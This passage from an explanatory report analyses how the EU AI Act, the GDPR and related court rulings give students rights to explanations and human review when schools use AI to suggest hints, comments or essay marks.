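Article 13 mainly benefits the school. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. This is largely system transparency, and Article 13 gives students no right to it.

Article 14 deals with human oversight and names automation bias explicitly. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

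- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output
- stop it

Being aware of a bias may not be enough to resist it. In the autocomplete experiments, for example, warnings about the AI's bias didn't reduce its influence. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", though it doesn't require schools to measure how many wrong marks their teachers approve. A student could argue that a teacher with one minute per essay can't oversee it effectively, even with a working override button.

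Article 86 gives students a right to an explanation when a school bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The student must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right to education. The school must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The right applies even if a teacher made the final decision.

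Suppose a student asks the school to explain a mark from the earlier essay scorer, which gave credit for length as well as evidence. The school might reply that software proposed the mark, and that the teacher read the essay and kept the mark because of the evidence. It is unclear whether this would be enough. Length could also count as a main element of the decision, or the school could argue that only the teacher's reasons matter. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck note that the Act doesn't specify how detailed an explanation must be or what form it should take.

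Article 86 doesn't entitle the student to a new mark or a second marker. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc argues that the article may have limited practical impact, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR.

#### When the rules start

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus". According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main rules for Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

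Article 86's start date is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives its original start date as 2 August 2026. Even if that date still stands, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A student would therefore probably struggle to rely on Article 86 today.

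### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Students can already use the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

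Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. When the organisation makes an automated decision of the kind covered by Article 22, people can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted both articles in cases about credit. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German agency had calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank had refused her one. The agency said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, a person could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the agency would claim to have decided nothing and the bank might not know how the agency had reached the score.

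*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a woman whose mobile phone operator had refused her a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed trade secrecy, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

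The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. A language model's plausible rationale wouldn't meet it if something else had produced the mark. But the Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can be true and still leave out an influence such as essay length.

### When a teacher merely confirms the mark

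According to Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, a mark that a system recommends and an educator formally confirms will generally fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision isn't solely automated. They see this as a weakness of the GDPR, given the risk of automation bias. On this reading, Article 22 would generally not apply even if a teacher confirmed software's scores for 200 final essays without opening any of them.

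There is a good case that Article 22 covers this teacher's marks anyway. Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and the person has the authority and competence to change the result. *SCHUFA* also helps the student, since the teacher draws on the score as strongly as anyone could.

A school could reply that *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, whereas a school can obtain and explain the information about its own marking. It could add that teachers are free to read the essays and are responsible for the marks. These arguments are more convincing when a teacher reads each essay and agrees with the score than when the teacher reads none. Neither ruling concerned a school, so the law is unsettled for cases in between, such as a teacher who skims the essays.

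Proving what happened would also be hard, because a high approval rate doesn't show whether the teacher read the essays. Records of how long each essay was open would be better evidence, but the school holds them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". For most kinds of personal data, it also lifts the general restriction on such decisions, provided that people can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A UK school could therefore find it easier than an EU school to let software decide a mark and offer human review afterwards. Courts and regulators will still have to decide whether a teacher's click to approve a mark counts as meaningful involvement.

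### A hint, a comment and a final mark

The table applies the EU rules to three kinds of suggestion, assuming that the draft guidelines are right and the postponed rules have taken effect:

| AI output | High-risk? | Specific right to an explanation | Specific right to human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint on a practice sum | No | No | No |
| Comment on an essay draft that doesn't count towards a grade | No | No | No |
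| Final mark, after the teacher reads the essay and decides | Yes | Yes, under Article 86 if the effects are serious enough | No, because a person has already decided |
| Final mark, confirmed without reading | Yes | Yes, under Article 86 or possibly the GDPR | Possibly, under the GDPR |

The student who wrote 2/5 therefore has no special right to know why the program sent its hint. They can usually ask to see the personal data behind the hint, such as a stored 10% estimate of their ability to add fractions. They could also ask the school to correct inaccurate data, though it is debatable whether a probability is inaccurate just because the student disagrees with it.

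The hint program could become high-risk even if its hints stayed the same. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system is a learning assistant that mainly supports students but also produces a report at the end of each unit. Teachers use those reports to help decide grades, so the system contributes to summative evaluation.

Likewise, an essay comment such as "You never answer the main objection" is formative feedback if the student only uses it to revise. If the software also proposes a mark for the draft that counts for 20% of the final grade, the system is high-risk. Students can ask for a copy of the comment in either case. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should apply to comments from software.

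Even for a final mark, the rights depend on how the mark affects the student. A student kept out of university by a mark has a much stronger case than one whose average moves from 71 to 72. Students may get more help from a school's ordinary appeals process, which can change a mark without requiring proof that software decided it.

### What is asked of schools and teachers

The AI Act doesn't explicitly require AI to be explainable, as Bellas and colleagues point out in their report for the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community. They go further than the Act and say teachers have an ethical responsibility to be able to explain to students, parents and colleagues why they use a particular tool. A teacher can do this without understanding the model, for instance by saying that it gives students feedback the same evening and that the teacher checks every mark.

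The report also recommends that AI systems tell users how accurate their outputs are, and that schools teach people what to ask about AI and how to judge the answers. The report is not official policy, since it gives its authors' views, not the European Commission's.

Two of those authors, Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, later worked out who needs which explanation. In their scheme, students get reasons for their own marks that they can act on. Teachers also see how the system behaves across many students, and administrators get audit records. A system can treat groups fairly on average and still be unfair to one student, so explanations of individual marks and explanations of the system's overall behaviour can't replace each other.

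All of this depends on teachers understanding AI well enough to use the explanations. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but under the Digital Omnibus they only have to take measures to support its development. The Official Journal of the European Union gives the burden on smaller organisations as the reason for the change.

### Is the high-risk category too broad?

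Kieser and colleagues object that the Act treats most educational AI as high-risk, including tools that pose little danger. High-risk systems need risk management, data controls, documentation and human oversight. A large company can spread the cost of complying over millions of users, but the developer of a free fractions program might give up. Kieser and colleagues therefore want finer categories that would protect low-stakes learning tools.

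They wrote before the draft guidelines appeared. The Commission's distinction between formative and summative evaluation would give them much of what they asked for, but it would also leave some real harms outside the high-risk rules. In the programming experiment described earlier, students learned less when a practice grader accepted their wrong answers, even though no grade depended on it. A practice tool may also affect a student hundreds of times a year, compared with once for a final mark. A lighter duty on providers, such as publishing how often their practice tools accept wrong answers, could address these harms without the full paperwork.
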